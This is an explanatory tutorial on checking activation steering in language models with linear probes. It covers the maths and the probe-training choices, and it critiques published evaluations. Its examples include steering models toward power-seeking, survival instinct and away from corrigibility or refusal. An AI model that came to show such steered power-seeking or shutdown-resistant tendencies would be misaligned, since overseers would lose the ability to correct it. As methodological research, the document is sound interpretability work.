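# Using linear probes to test whether activation steering moves a model toward a target behaviour

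## What are probes, steering vectors and behaviour regions?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of processing stages. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can copy the numbers at any stage, or change them before the next stage runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers from one stage to predict a label, such as whether the model will refuse a request. Activation steering changes the numbers while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector, to shift what the model writes.

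Some researchers use a probe to check whether steering worked. They apply it to the steered model's activations and treat a higher score as a sign that the model has moved toward the target behaviour. How far that inference holds depends on what the probe measures and what the steering vector does inside the model.

Suppose a researcher tests a model for power-seeking with several hundred questions, each with two possible answers, one of which gives the model more power than its task needs. In one question, the model manages a charity's mailing list, and the director offers it control of the bank account as well. Answer (A) accepts and answer (B) declines. The target behaviour is choosing the power-seeking answer, which is (A) here but may be (B) in other questions.

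### Activations and the residual stream

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then revises these vectors in a series of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran some experiments on GPT-2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 numbers each.

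Each layer has two main components. Attention carries information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network transforms each position on its own. Neither component overwrites the activation. Each computes a contribution and adds it to what is already there. If one leaves out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do, the update at layer $\ell$ is

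$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the contribution from attention and $m_\ell$ the contribution from the feed-forward network. Applying the rule layer after layer gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

with $h_0$ the vector that the token started from. This running sum is the residual stream. A vector that someone adds at layer 10 is therefore still in the sum at layer 11, unless a later layer happens to write something that cancels it. It also enters the input from which every later layer computes its own contribution, so it has further effects that the addition alone does not determine.

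A question of 60 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 1,920 activations, and the researcher must choose which to use. Position matters because attention in these models runs only backward, so an activation can carry information about earlier tokens but not later ones. The activation at the word "charity", for example, contains nothing about the offer of the bank account, which comes later in the question. Researchers therefore tend to use late positions, such as the answer letter or the last token before the model starts to write.

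### Labels and the probe

Probes and steering vectors both start from labelled activations, here 1 for power-seeking and 0 for its absence. The label can describe either text the model was given or what the model itself did. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, labelled text they supplied. They appended an answer letter to each question and recorded the activation at that letter, once with the letter that matched the behaviour and once with its opposite. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) labels examples by what the model did, in that case whether it called an external tool. The difference matters for power-seeking because a probe could learn to recognise when the model is processing a power-seeking answer without helping to predict when it will give one.

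A probe could also succeed by detecting the answer's letter if the power-seeking answer were always (A). Panickssery and colleagues found that their activations always separated by letter, whatever the behaviour, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. This separation sometimes appeared abruptly. For refusal in Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, it was not visible at layer 9 but was visible at layer 10.

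The usual probe is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $w$ holds one weight for each of its coordinates, and $b$ is the bias, a single number. The weighted sum $z = w \cdot h + b$ is the logit. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the logit into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for activations with label 1 and low for the rest. It does not change the language model. "Probe score" can mean either the logit or the probability.

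The probe predicts power-seeking when $p$ is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when the logit is at least zero. The points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$ form the probe's boundary. With two coordinates the boundary is a line, and with 1,600 it is a flat surface of 1,599 dimensions. The vector $w$ stands at a right angle to it. To find how far an activation lies from the boundary, walk from $h$ straight back along $w$ for a distance $d$ until the logit reaches zero. Each unit of distance lowers the logit by $\|w\|$, the length of $w$, so

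$$d = \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\|w\|}$$

and the logit is this distance times $\|w\|$. The distance is signed: positive on the power-seeking side, negative on the other.

In a two-dimensional example with $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $h = (1, 1)$, the logit is $3 + 4 - 5 = 2$. Since $w$ has length 5, the activation is $2/5 = 0.4$ units from the boundary, and its probability is about 0.88. At twice that distance the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.98, and at three times the distance they are 6 and 0.998. The logit grows in proportion to distance while the probability levels off near 1, so two activations with probabilities near 1 may be at very different distances from the boundary. Doubling both $w$ and $b$ doubles every logit without moving the boundary, so a logit of 6 can correspond to different distances in different probes.

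### Steering

Additive steering replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. The later layers then compute from $h'$, and the model's weights stay as they were.

The usual choice of $v$ is the mean difference, which is the average activation with the behaviour (labelled 1 in the power-seeking example) minus the average activation without it (labelled 0). When the examples come in pairs that share a question and differ only in the answer letter, the effects of the question that are common to both activations, such as those of its topic and length, tend to cancel. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise further.

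*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) gives the common reason to expect that moving activations in a straight line will change a behaviour: the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model's activations decompose into directions that each correspond to a feature of meaning or behaviour. This is still a hypothesis, and steering results are part of the evidence for it. The same paper lists a second source for $v$, the weights of a trained linear classifier. One set of labelled activations can therefore supply both the steering vector and the probe that checks its effect.

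Papers apply the vector in different ways, which affects what a given strength means. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) rescales $v$ to length 1, so $\alpha$ is the distance the activation moves. With an unscaled mean difference, $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by the whole gap between the two averages. The paper adds the vector at layer 40, halfway through the network, at every token position. It always uses the model's most probable next token, so random sampling can't cause differences between outputs, and it includes a run with $\alpha = 0$ as a control.

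Testing whether steering works requires a behavioural measure, which is taken from the model's output. Panickssery and colleagues used the probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour, averaged over 50 test questions. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding a "survival instinct" vector with a multiplier of 1 raised that probability from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.28. The sycophancy vector worked less well, since the probability fell slightly from its unsteered value of 0.63 whether the vector was added (0.60) or subtracted (0.56).

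### Where the two techniques came from

Most of the method dates from before 2025. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors held. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, which measure temperature at many places without changing it. Steering developed from arithmetic on word vectors in 2013 and from work on image models in 2016, where shifting along one direction made a face smile. According to Barez and colleagues, Giulianelli and colleagues showed in 2018 that a trained probe could itself steer a language model. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find steering vectors,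 with a separate optimisation for each vector. In 2023 Turner and colleagues replaced this search with subtraction, taking the activations of one prompt from those of another, such as "Hate" from "Love". The same year Li and colleagues used probes to find the attention heads where true and false statements differ, and steered those heads along the mean difference. Panickssery and colleagues then averaged the differences in activations over many pairs of prompts.

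### Why read activations after steering?

A steered activation is an activation from a forward pass with steering switched on, taken at the steered layer or a later one. Applying a probe to it takes one weighted sum, which for GPT-2-XL means 1,600 multiplications. Measuring behaviour in open-ended text takes much more work, because the model first has to write answers, which then have to be graded. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it showed. With a probe, researchers don't need a judge model or have to decide how to instruct one.

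Researchers also hope that a probe can detect shifts too small to change the text. Suppose steering raises the probability of the power-seeking answer to a two-option question from 0.10 to 0.40. A model that always outputs its most probable token still gives the other answer, so counting answers shows no change. This is a weak argument for using a probe on two-option questions, since the researcher can look at the output probabilities directly. It is stronger for free text, where no single token carries the behaviour and a small shift may leave every sentence looking much the same. The researcher can also read a probe at each layer after the intervention to see whether the shift lasts or fades.

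*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose test behaviours include power-seeking, describes moving activations toward the "target behavior region". For power-seeking, we can define this region as the part of activation space occupied by activations from unsteered runs in which the model chooses the power-seeking answer. A probe marks the region only approximately, because its boundary divides the whole space in two and assigns everything on one side to power-seeking, including places where no unsteered activation has ever been.

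### Readable, moved, behaves differently

Suppose, then, that the power-seeking score goes up under steering. Three claims are easy to run together at this point:

- Power-seeking is readable from the activations: a probe predicts the label on questions outside its training set.
- The intervention moved the reading: the probe score is higher with the vector than without it.
- The behaviour changed: the model chooses the power-seeking answer more often.

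None of these implies the next. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) makes this point for speech recognition.

It is a modest finding that a probe can read a property from a network's activations, because a probe can do well even on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a handwritten-digit network before training it, the probe's error was 8% on the raw images and 2% on the activations produced by the random layers. Steering also does not always change a probe's scores. If the added vector is parallel to the probe's boundary, every activation at that layer shifts but every score stays the same.

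The most important question in practice is whether a change in a probe's score comes with a change in behaviour. It may not, because the probe and the language model are trained separately. The probe learns whatever predicts the label, and its training does not test whether the model's later layers use the same information. Barez and colleagues note that this information may be left over from earlier processing. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations. If a probe detects information about power-seeking that the model does not use, a researcher could raise the score without changing the model's answers. A steering vector can also change the answers through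 a pathway that the probe does not pick up, in which case counting the answers would reveal a change that does not appear in the score.

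## How is a probe applied to steered activations?

A researcher trains a probe on the model running normally and then applies it, unchanged, to the same model running with steering. For the power-seeking questions, the steps are:

1. Collect labelled activations from unsteered runs.
2. Divide the questions into separate sets for building the steering vector, training the probe, checking the probe and testing the steering.
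3. Train the probe.
4. Check the probe on unsteered activations from questions outside its training set.
5. Run the test questions with the steering vector added at one layer, at several strengths including zero.
6. Take the activation at a chosen layer and token from each run and compute its probe score.
7. Plot the scores against steering strength, with the zero-strength score as the baseline.

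Barez and colleagues describe how steering can be used to test a probe. The test steers along a direction such as the probe's own weights, and a consistent change in behaviour counts as evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. When a probe is instead used to test steering, any fault in the probe carries over into the result.

### Training and checking the probe

The activations should come from the same version of the model that the researcher will steer, since further training can change the relevant directions. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) extracts its steering vectors from the same fine-tuned model that it steers. For each behaviour, it combines 20 questions with five system prompts that favour the behaviour and five that oppose it, and samples each combination five times. This gives 500 responses for each set of prompts before filtering, but they cover only 20 questions.

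Five responses to one question under one system prompt may be nearly identical. If three are in the probe's training set and two are in its test set, the probe can score well on the test set because it was trained on near-copies. Keeping all responses to a question in the same set avoids this. *Behavioral Couplings* keeps its 20 questions separate from the ones it uses to evaluate steering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* has only 100 items, half for training and half for testing. With 50 test items, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a small steering effect would be hard to distinguish from noise.

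Training a logistic-regression probe usually means minimising the binary cross-entropy loss, as *Therefore I am. I Think* does. For one activation with label $y$ and predicted probability $p$, the loss is

$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

If the label is 1, the loss is 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5 and 4.6 for a prediction of 0.01, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on the weights.

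High accuracy on the training data means little. A linear probe on GPT-2-XL has 1,600 weights and a bias, so it can fit any labelling of up to 1,601 affinely independent activations, even a random one. A training set of several hundred questions is well within that limit. The researcher therefore needs to measure accuracy on held-out questions, where guessing would give 50% if the two labels are equally common.

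The probe's scores on held-out activations also provide a scale for interpreting the steered scores. If unsteered power-seeking activations have an average logit of 3 and the other unsteered activations average −3, then a steered average of 2 is close to the normal power-seeking value. A steered average of 12 is far outside the normal range, although the probe would classify both as power-seeking.

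### Choosing where to steer

Researchers often use probe accuracy to choose the steering layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* found a range of layers over which its probe was about equally accurate and steered in the middle of that range, which left half the network for the vector to act on. However, probe accuracy shows where the behaviour is readable, and steering may change the behaviour most at a different layer. A more direct method is to steer at each layer in turn and compare the results, but this takes many more runs.

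The steering strength also has to be found by search. *Therefore I am. I Think* tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12, both adding and subtracting its vector. A strength that works at one layer may be useless at another. In one set of experiments with K-Steering, a 2025 method that moves activations along a classifier's gradient, the best step size for Llama-3.2-3B was 0.7 at layer 4, 4.5 at layer 14 and 25 at layer 27. Too large a push makes the text incoherent, so free-text answers need to be checked for coherence at each strength tested.

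Methods differ in the token positions where they add the steering vector. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the mean-difference method of Panickssery and colleagues, adds it at every position after the user's prompt, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes. *Therefore I am. I Think* adds its vector both while the model processes the prompt and while it generates the response. If steering starts after the prompt, probing activations within the prompt cannot show its effect, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens and those activations are the same as without steering.

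### Choosing where to read

The probe should be read at the layer it was trained on, because its weights may pick out something else in another layer's activations. If that is also the steered layer, adding the steering vector raises or lowers the probe's logit by a fixed amount, before the model has computed anything from the vector. If the probe is read at a later layer, its score also depends on how the layers in between process the steered activations.

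A probe should also be applied at the same token position it was trained on. A probe trained at the answer letter will not work at the last token before the model answers, because there is no answer yet to recognise. The researcher should instead train a probe on activations from that earlier token, using the answers the model went on to give as labels.

For longer responses, the usual choice is between the last token and an average over all the response tokens. Attention lets the last token draw on the whole response, but its activation also reflects that particular token. In an example from the training data of Raval and colleagues, the excited response ends with two exclamation marks and the neutral one with a full stop. A classifier trained on last tokens could separate the pair by punctuation alone. Averaging reduces the influence of any one token, but it also dilutes a behaviour that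 appears in only a few words. For a linear probe and a response of $T$ tokens, averaging the activations gives the same logit as averaging the tokens' logits:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w \cdot h_t + b\right)$$

Averaging probabilities generally gives a different result from averaging the activations and then computing a probability, because the sigmoid is not linear. A researcher who reports an average probability has to specify whether the averaging came before or after the sigmoid.

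The researcher also chooses whether the steered and unsteered runs process the same text. If both runs use the same fixed text, any difference in probe score comes from the steering vector. If the steered model generates its own response and the researcher applies the probe to activations from that response, a higher score may come from the vector, the different words, or both. To separate these effects, the researcher can run the steered model's response through the unsteered model. If the score stays high, the words alone are enough to produce it.

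Running the steered model on fixed text is better for measuring what the steering vector does inside the model. Letting the model generate freely is closer to how people would use it, but the probe's score then partly reflects the generated text, which a human or another model could rate directly.

### Reporting the scores

Researchers summarise probe scores as a mean probability, a shift in the mean logit, or a target rate, which is the share of steered activations that the probe assigns to the target class. These can give different impressions of the same data. Suppose steering raises the logit by 2 on each of four questions, and doubling the strength raises it by 4:

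| Run | Logits | Mean logit | Mean probability | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −5, −1.5, −1, 1 | −1.625 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Weak steering | −3, 0.5, 1, 3 | 0.375 | 0.59 | 75% |
| Strong steering | −1, 2.5, 3, 5 | 2.375 | 0.78 | 75% |

The mean logit rises by the same amount with each increase in steering strength. The target rate rises sharply after the first increase but doesn't change after the second, because no further question crosses the boundary. The mean probability rises less the second time, because one question is already on the flat upper part of the sigmoid and two more move onto it. The sigmoid is also flat far below zero, so weak steering raises the first question's probability by only 4 percentage points and the second's by 44, though both logits rise by 2. The logit shift is the best summary of how far a linear probe's output moved, while the target rate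 depends heavily on how many activations started near the boundary.

A full curve is also more informative than its highest point. *Behavioral Couplings* reports a behaviour's highest rate across 32 layers and every strength tested. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be above the baseline even when steering has no effect. Choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and reporting the result on another removes this bias.

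### K-Steering: comparing methods with a classifier

K-Steering trains a classifier to predict several labels from an activation. During generation, it uses the gradient of the classifier's output to find the direction in which a small step most increases the scores of the wanted labels, and moves the activation in that direction. The direction varies between activations because the classifier is a nonlinear network with three layers.

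Its developers evaluated it with a second classifier, which they trained on held-out activations from the model's final layer and never used to compute steering steps. This classifier has the same design as the steering classifiers, so it is also a nonlinear network, not a linear probe. Its boundary can curve, and its logit is not proportional to the distance from that boundary.

K-Steering's developers compared it with CAA and with Deep Causal Transcoding (DCT), which finds steering vectors without labels. They tested the methods on two sets of questions. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in different tones, such as casual or cautious, and DebateMix has 978 that it can argue in any of ten debating styles. They steered toward one, two or three tones or debating styles at once.

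For each method they first looked for the largest strength that kept the text coherent. They ran a binary search of 12 rounds, in which GPT-4o-mini rated 20 responses for coherence at each strength. The evaluation classifier then chose the steering layer for K-Steering and CAA, by the average rise in its score over 100 inputs. For DCT, it chose which of 256 vectors to use for each label. Finally, the same classifier compared the methods. The table gives the average change in its probabilities relative to the unsteered model, in the order CAA / DCT / K-Steering:

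| Questions and model | One label | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo-2-7B | 0.11 / 0.18 / 0.37 | 0.13 / 0.15 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.09 |
| ToneBank, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.07 |
| ToneBank, Mistral-7B | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.12 / 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.07 |
| DebateMix, OLMo-2-7B | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.24 / 0.16 / 0.25 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.09 |
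| DebateMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 / 0.29 / 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.09 |

K-Steering has the highest score in 13 of the 15 cells and ties with DCT in another. In the remaining cell, Mistral with two tones, CAA leads 0.12 to 0.09. The developers write that K-Steering beat both alternatives in every cell except the tie, so either that entry or that claim is wrong. They also applied the classifier to four more familiar attributes, using questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. K-Steering scored highest on all four, for example 0.43 on refusal against 0.37 for CAA and 0.11 for DCT.

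Using one classifier both to choose the settings and to score them favours settings that exploit its mistakes. Training that classifier on separate activations helps, but K-Steering still follows the gradient of another classifier with the same design and labels, so the two may make similar mistakes.

The developers therefore checked the evaluation classifier against a language-model judge. For each model, question set and number of labels, they took the combination of labels on which the classifier saw the largest gap between K-Steering and CAA. They generated 100 responses with each method, and GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly the target labels appeared. These are the judge's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, in the order K-Steering / CAA:

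| Questions and model | One label | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank, OLMo-2-7B | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.26 |
| ToneBank, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.33 |
| ToneBank, Mistral-7B | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.30 |
| DebateMix, OLMo-2-7B | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.11 |
| DebateMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.34 |

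The judge and the classifier picked the same winner in 10 of the 15 comparisons. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the developers had chosen the cases with the largest gaps in classifier score, where agreement should be easiest, and tossing a coin would give 10 or more matches about 15% of the time. In three of the matches, the judge's scores differed by only 0.01.

The classifier disagreed with the judge in exactly the cases where the judge preferred CAA, which means it favoured K-Steering in all 15. A rule that always picked K-Steering would have agreed with the judge just as often, so the check can't show whether the classifier would favour CAA when CAA works better.

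Agreement was lowest with three labels, at two matches out of five. Changes of less than 0.10 in the classifier's probabilities were common in that case, and the developers suggest that such changes may not be visible in the text. This is plausible. If so, a small rise in the classifier's score is poor evidence that the model's writing has visibly changed.

They also ran a test in which they steered all the layers of Llama-3.2-3B at once, toward one debating style and away from another, and scored the results only with a judge. Of the six pairs of styles, K-Steering and CAA won two each and tied on the other two. The different set-up may explain why K-Steering's lead disappeared, but the result is still a reason not to assume that large gaps in the classifier's scores reflect equally large differences in the text.

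### Curveball steering: a linear classifier at the last layer

Raval and colleagues used a linear classifier in experiments that compared ordinary steering with Curveball steering, which moves activations along a curve. Curveball steering describes each activation with 20 coordinates that are polynomial functions of the original ones. It moves the activation in a straight line in those coordinates, in the direction from the average without the behaviour to the average with it, and maps the result back to the original space. Because the mapping is nonlinear, the path in the original space bends, and its direction and length depend on the starting point. Ordinary steering adds the mean difference, rescaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength.

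They steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at layer 10 and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct at layer 22, where the examples with and without each behaviour separated well. A language model generated between 5,682 and 9,778 examples for each behaviour or trait, half with it and half without. In the multiple-choice data, they shuffled the answer letters so that the label could not be predicted from the letter.

For four behaviours, they measured the largest rise in the probability of the matching answer as they varied the steering strength. For four traits in free text, a language-model judge rated each response from 0 to 100, and they reported the average rise in its rating:

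| Behaviour or trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (points of probability) | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness (points of judge rating) | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
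| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons. Linear steering did better on corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown by humans), humour, rudeness and excitement in Llama and on humour in Phi, and the two tied on excitement in Phi. Some of linear steering's leads were large. For example, it raised Llama's rudeness rating by more than three times as much as Curveball did. In Phi, linear steering barely changed the multiple-choice answers but raised the trait ratings by at least 61 points, so the weak multiple-choice results were not due to layer 22 being generally unresponsive to linear steering.

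As an additional measure, Raval and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the labels from activations. They then let the steered model write a response, took the activation at the last layer and last response token, and computed the probability that the behaviour was present. They treated this probability as a sign of movement toward the target region. Because the activation comes from the last layer, it can include the effects of steering on every layer after the steered one. But the score may also reflect the words of the response, since the model wrote them freely before the activation was taken. The judge rates those same words, so the two measures could agree without the classifier adding much information about the model's internal state.

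Raval and colleagues write that the classifiers performed "similarly" to the judge. They plot the classifier scores against steering strength, but they don't report a correlation or rate of agreement with the judge's scores, or the classifiers' accuracy on held-out data. "Similarly" could mean that both scores rose with steering strength, or that both ranked the two steering methods in the same order. Only a matching ranking would support using the classifiers to compare methods.

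They could have settled this by counting how often the classifier agreed with the judge in their own results. The judge rated four traits in two models, and by its ratings linear steering won four of these eight comparisons, Curveball won three and one was a tie. A classifier that always favoured one method could match at most four of the eight, so this would have been a fairer test than the K-Steering comparison, where the classifier's scores gave the same winner every time.

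## How much of the score change does the intervention guarantee?

When a researcher adds a steering vector at one layer and reads a linear probe at that same layer, the entire change in the logit follows from arithmetic. The steered activation is $h + \alpha v$, so its logit is

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha (w \cdot v)$$

The logit changes by $\alpha (w \cdot v)$. This change doesn't depend on the activation $h$, so it is the same for every question, and one can calculate it from the probe and the steering vector without running the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar result, in which the log-odds of a concept change in proportion to steering strength, regardless of the activation.

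Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use this fact to set the steering strength. They steer along the probe's own weights, rescaled to length 1, so that $w \cdot v = \|w\|$. To raise an activation from logit $g$ to a target logit $g_0$, they need a strength of

$$\alpha = \frac{g_0 - g}{\|w\|}$$

and they leave the activation alone if it is already past the target. With weights of length 1 and a starting logit of −3, a target probability of 0.99 (a logit of 4.6) takes a strength of 7.6. Reading the same probe afterwards and counting the 0.99 as evidence that steering worked would be circular.

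The probe weights used in $w \cdot v$ must be scaled for raw activations. Gao and colleagues standardise each coordinate before training, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then divide each weight by that standard deviation to get a direction they can add to raw activations. For example, a weight of 2 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 0.2, and $w \cdot v$ should use 0.2.

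### Why the mean difference raises the score

The sign of the shift depends on $w \cdot v$. Suppose $v$ is the mean difference, $\Delta\mu$, and the probe is a Fisher discriminant, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define as

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

up to scale. Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how activations with the same label vary. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which examples of one class already differ a lot from each other. Steering along the mean difference then changes the logit by $\alpha$ times

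$$w \cdot \Delta\mu = \Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

which is positive whenever the two averages differ. To see why, choose axes along which the activations vary independently, with variance $\sigma_i^2$ on axis $i$. The expression becomes $\sum_i \Delta\mu_i^2 / \sigma_i^2$, a sum of squares divided by positive numbers. With $\Delta\mu = (2, 2)$ and variances of 1 and 4, for example, $w = (2, 0.5)$ and the product is 5, even though $w$ and $\Delta\mu$ point in different directions. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a positive number $\lambda$ to every variance. The sum remains positive.

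The result extends to any linear probe, because $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ equals the probe's average logit on activations with the behaviour minus its average logit on those without it. This difference is negative only if the probe scores activations without the behaviour higher on average. So steering along the mean difference will raise the same-layer score of any useful probe, provided that the probe also works on the examples used to compute the vector.

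The guaranteed rise can also be large. If the probe's average logit is 3 for activations with power-seeking and −3 for those without it, adding the unscaled mean difference once raises every logit by 6. A question that started at −3 now scores 3, the average for power-seeking activations. This would happen even if the vector had no effect on the later layers.

A same-layer probe is therefore also a poor way to compare steering vectors. Among vectors of a given length, the one parallel to $w$ raises the logit most, so it would rank first whatever its effect on the model's answers. The best direction for detecting a behaviour need not be the most effective one for changing it.

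### A worked example

Suppose $w$ and $v$ both have length 1, $w \cdot v = 0.8$, and a power-seeking question starts at a logit of −3. Steering with a strength of 10 adds 8 to the logit, bringing it to 5 and raising the probability from 0.047 to 0.993.

Compare a random direction of length 1 in a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. If we turn the axes so that $w$ lies along the first one, then $w \cdot v$ is just the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of all 4,096 coordinates sum to 1, and in a random direction each has the same average, so the square of the first averages 1/4,096. The typical size of $w \cdot v$ is the square root of this, 1/64 or about 0.016. Half of random directions have a negative product and lower the score. The table uses a positive one of typical size:

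| Steering strength | Logit, steering vector | Probability | Logit, random direction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.047 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.731 | −2.92 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | −2.84 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 13 | 0.999998 | −2.69 | 0.064 |

The random direction would need a strength of 512 to add 8 to the logit. The steering vector's advantage comes entirely from its angle to $w$, and calculating it doesn't involve a language model. At the steered layer, beating a random direction therefore shows only that $v$ lines up with $w$ better than chance, and the way researchers build $v$ more or less ensures that it will.

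### Saturation

Between strengths 10 and 20, the activation moves as far as it did between 0 and 10, and the logit rises by another 8, but the probability rises by less than 0.007. The logits lie on a straight line, and the bend in the probability curve comes from the sigmoid. Someone who saw only the probabilities might conclude that steering had reached its full effect at a strength of 10, or mistake the steep middle of the curve for a threshold in the model. Reporting logits beside probabilities prevents both mistakes.

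The model's own outputs can also level off, for different reasons. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer in which a concept is a set of tokens. It proves that as steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, with tokens outside the target concept peaking earlier. A same-layer logit keeps rising with steering strength, so it can't be used to detect when steering has gone too far.

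Different measures of the same activations can level off at different steering strengths. In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, Zhao (2026) steered a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, toward a concise persona. Zhao measured both the cosine between the last-layer activation and the output directions of three target tokens, and the rank of those tokens among all possible next tokens. As the steering strength rose from 1.0 to 1.5, the cosine stayed at 0.124, while the rank improved from 390 to 274 and the average response shrank from 145 characters to 42.

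### Reading the probe at a later layer

Reading the probe further on does not remove the guaranteed part, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. Let $\ell$ be the steered layer and $r$ the later layer where the researcher reads the probe. In the steered run, the sum starts from $h_\ell + \alpha v$, and the layers in between also make different contributions because their inputs have changed. With a prime marking the steered run,

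$$h'_r = h_r + \alpha v + R, \qquad R = \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{r} \left[(a'_k - a_k) + (m'_k - m_k)\right]$$

The logit of the layer-$r$ probe, whose weights are $w_r$, changes by

$$\alpha (w_r \cdot v) + w_r \cdot R$$

The term $\alpha (w_r \cdot v)$ comes directly from the intervention and is the same for every input. The term $w_r \cdot R$ comes from the change in the outputs of the layers between the intervention and the probe, so only this term depends on how the model processes the vector.

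In general, the researcher has to run the model to find $R$. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out, a vector in the residual stream changes the next layer's attention weights (through the queries and keys), the values that attention copies, and the output of the feed-forward network. Some of this can still be predicted. If the researcher adds the same vector at every position, the values at every position contain the same extra piece, apart from the effects of rescaling. Attention takes an average of those values with weights that sum to 1, so the extra piece comes through whatever the weights are. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses this fact to study a vector added just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector acted partly by reaching the output directly and partly through the last feed-forward network, and largely bypassed attention. In the terms used here, the direct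 route is the carried-over vector and the feed-forward route is part of $R$.

The carried-over term cannot explain why steering moves some inputs more than others. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) added one vector to Llama 3 8B's activations on 512 pairs of human-written and machine-written texts. A measure of the change in the final representation averaged −1.67 for the human texts and 0.39 for the machine texts. If that measure is linear, the carried-over vector contributed equally to both averages, so the gap of 2.06 came from the later layers. A researcher with a probe can make the same comparison by measuring how much the logit shift varies between questions.

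Bourrel and colleagues measured the score at each layer of speech-recognition models, using a separate probe for each layer. In one run, they steered recordings of male speakers toward "female" in Wav2Vec2. Steering raised the target rate from 8.09% to 99.87% at the next layer, but at the last layer the rate was 40.56%, compared with 39.67% without steering. The effect lasted in a run with Whisper, where the target rate was also 99.87% at the next layer and was still 96.53% at the last, compared with 5.13% without steering.

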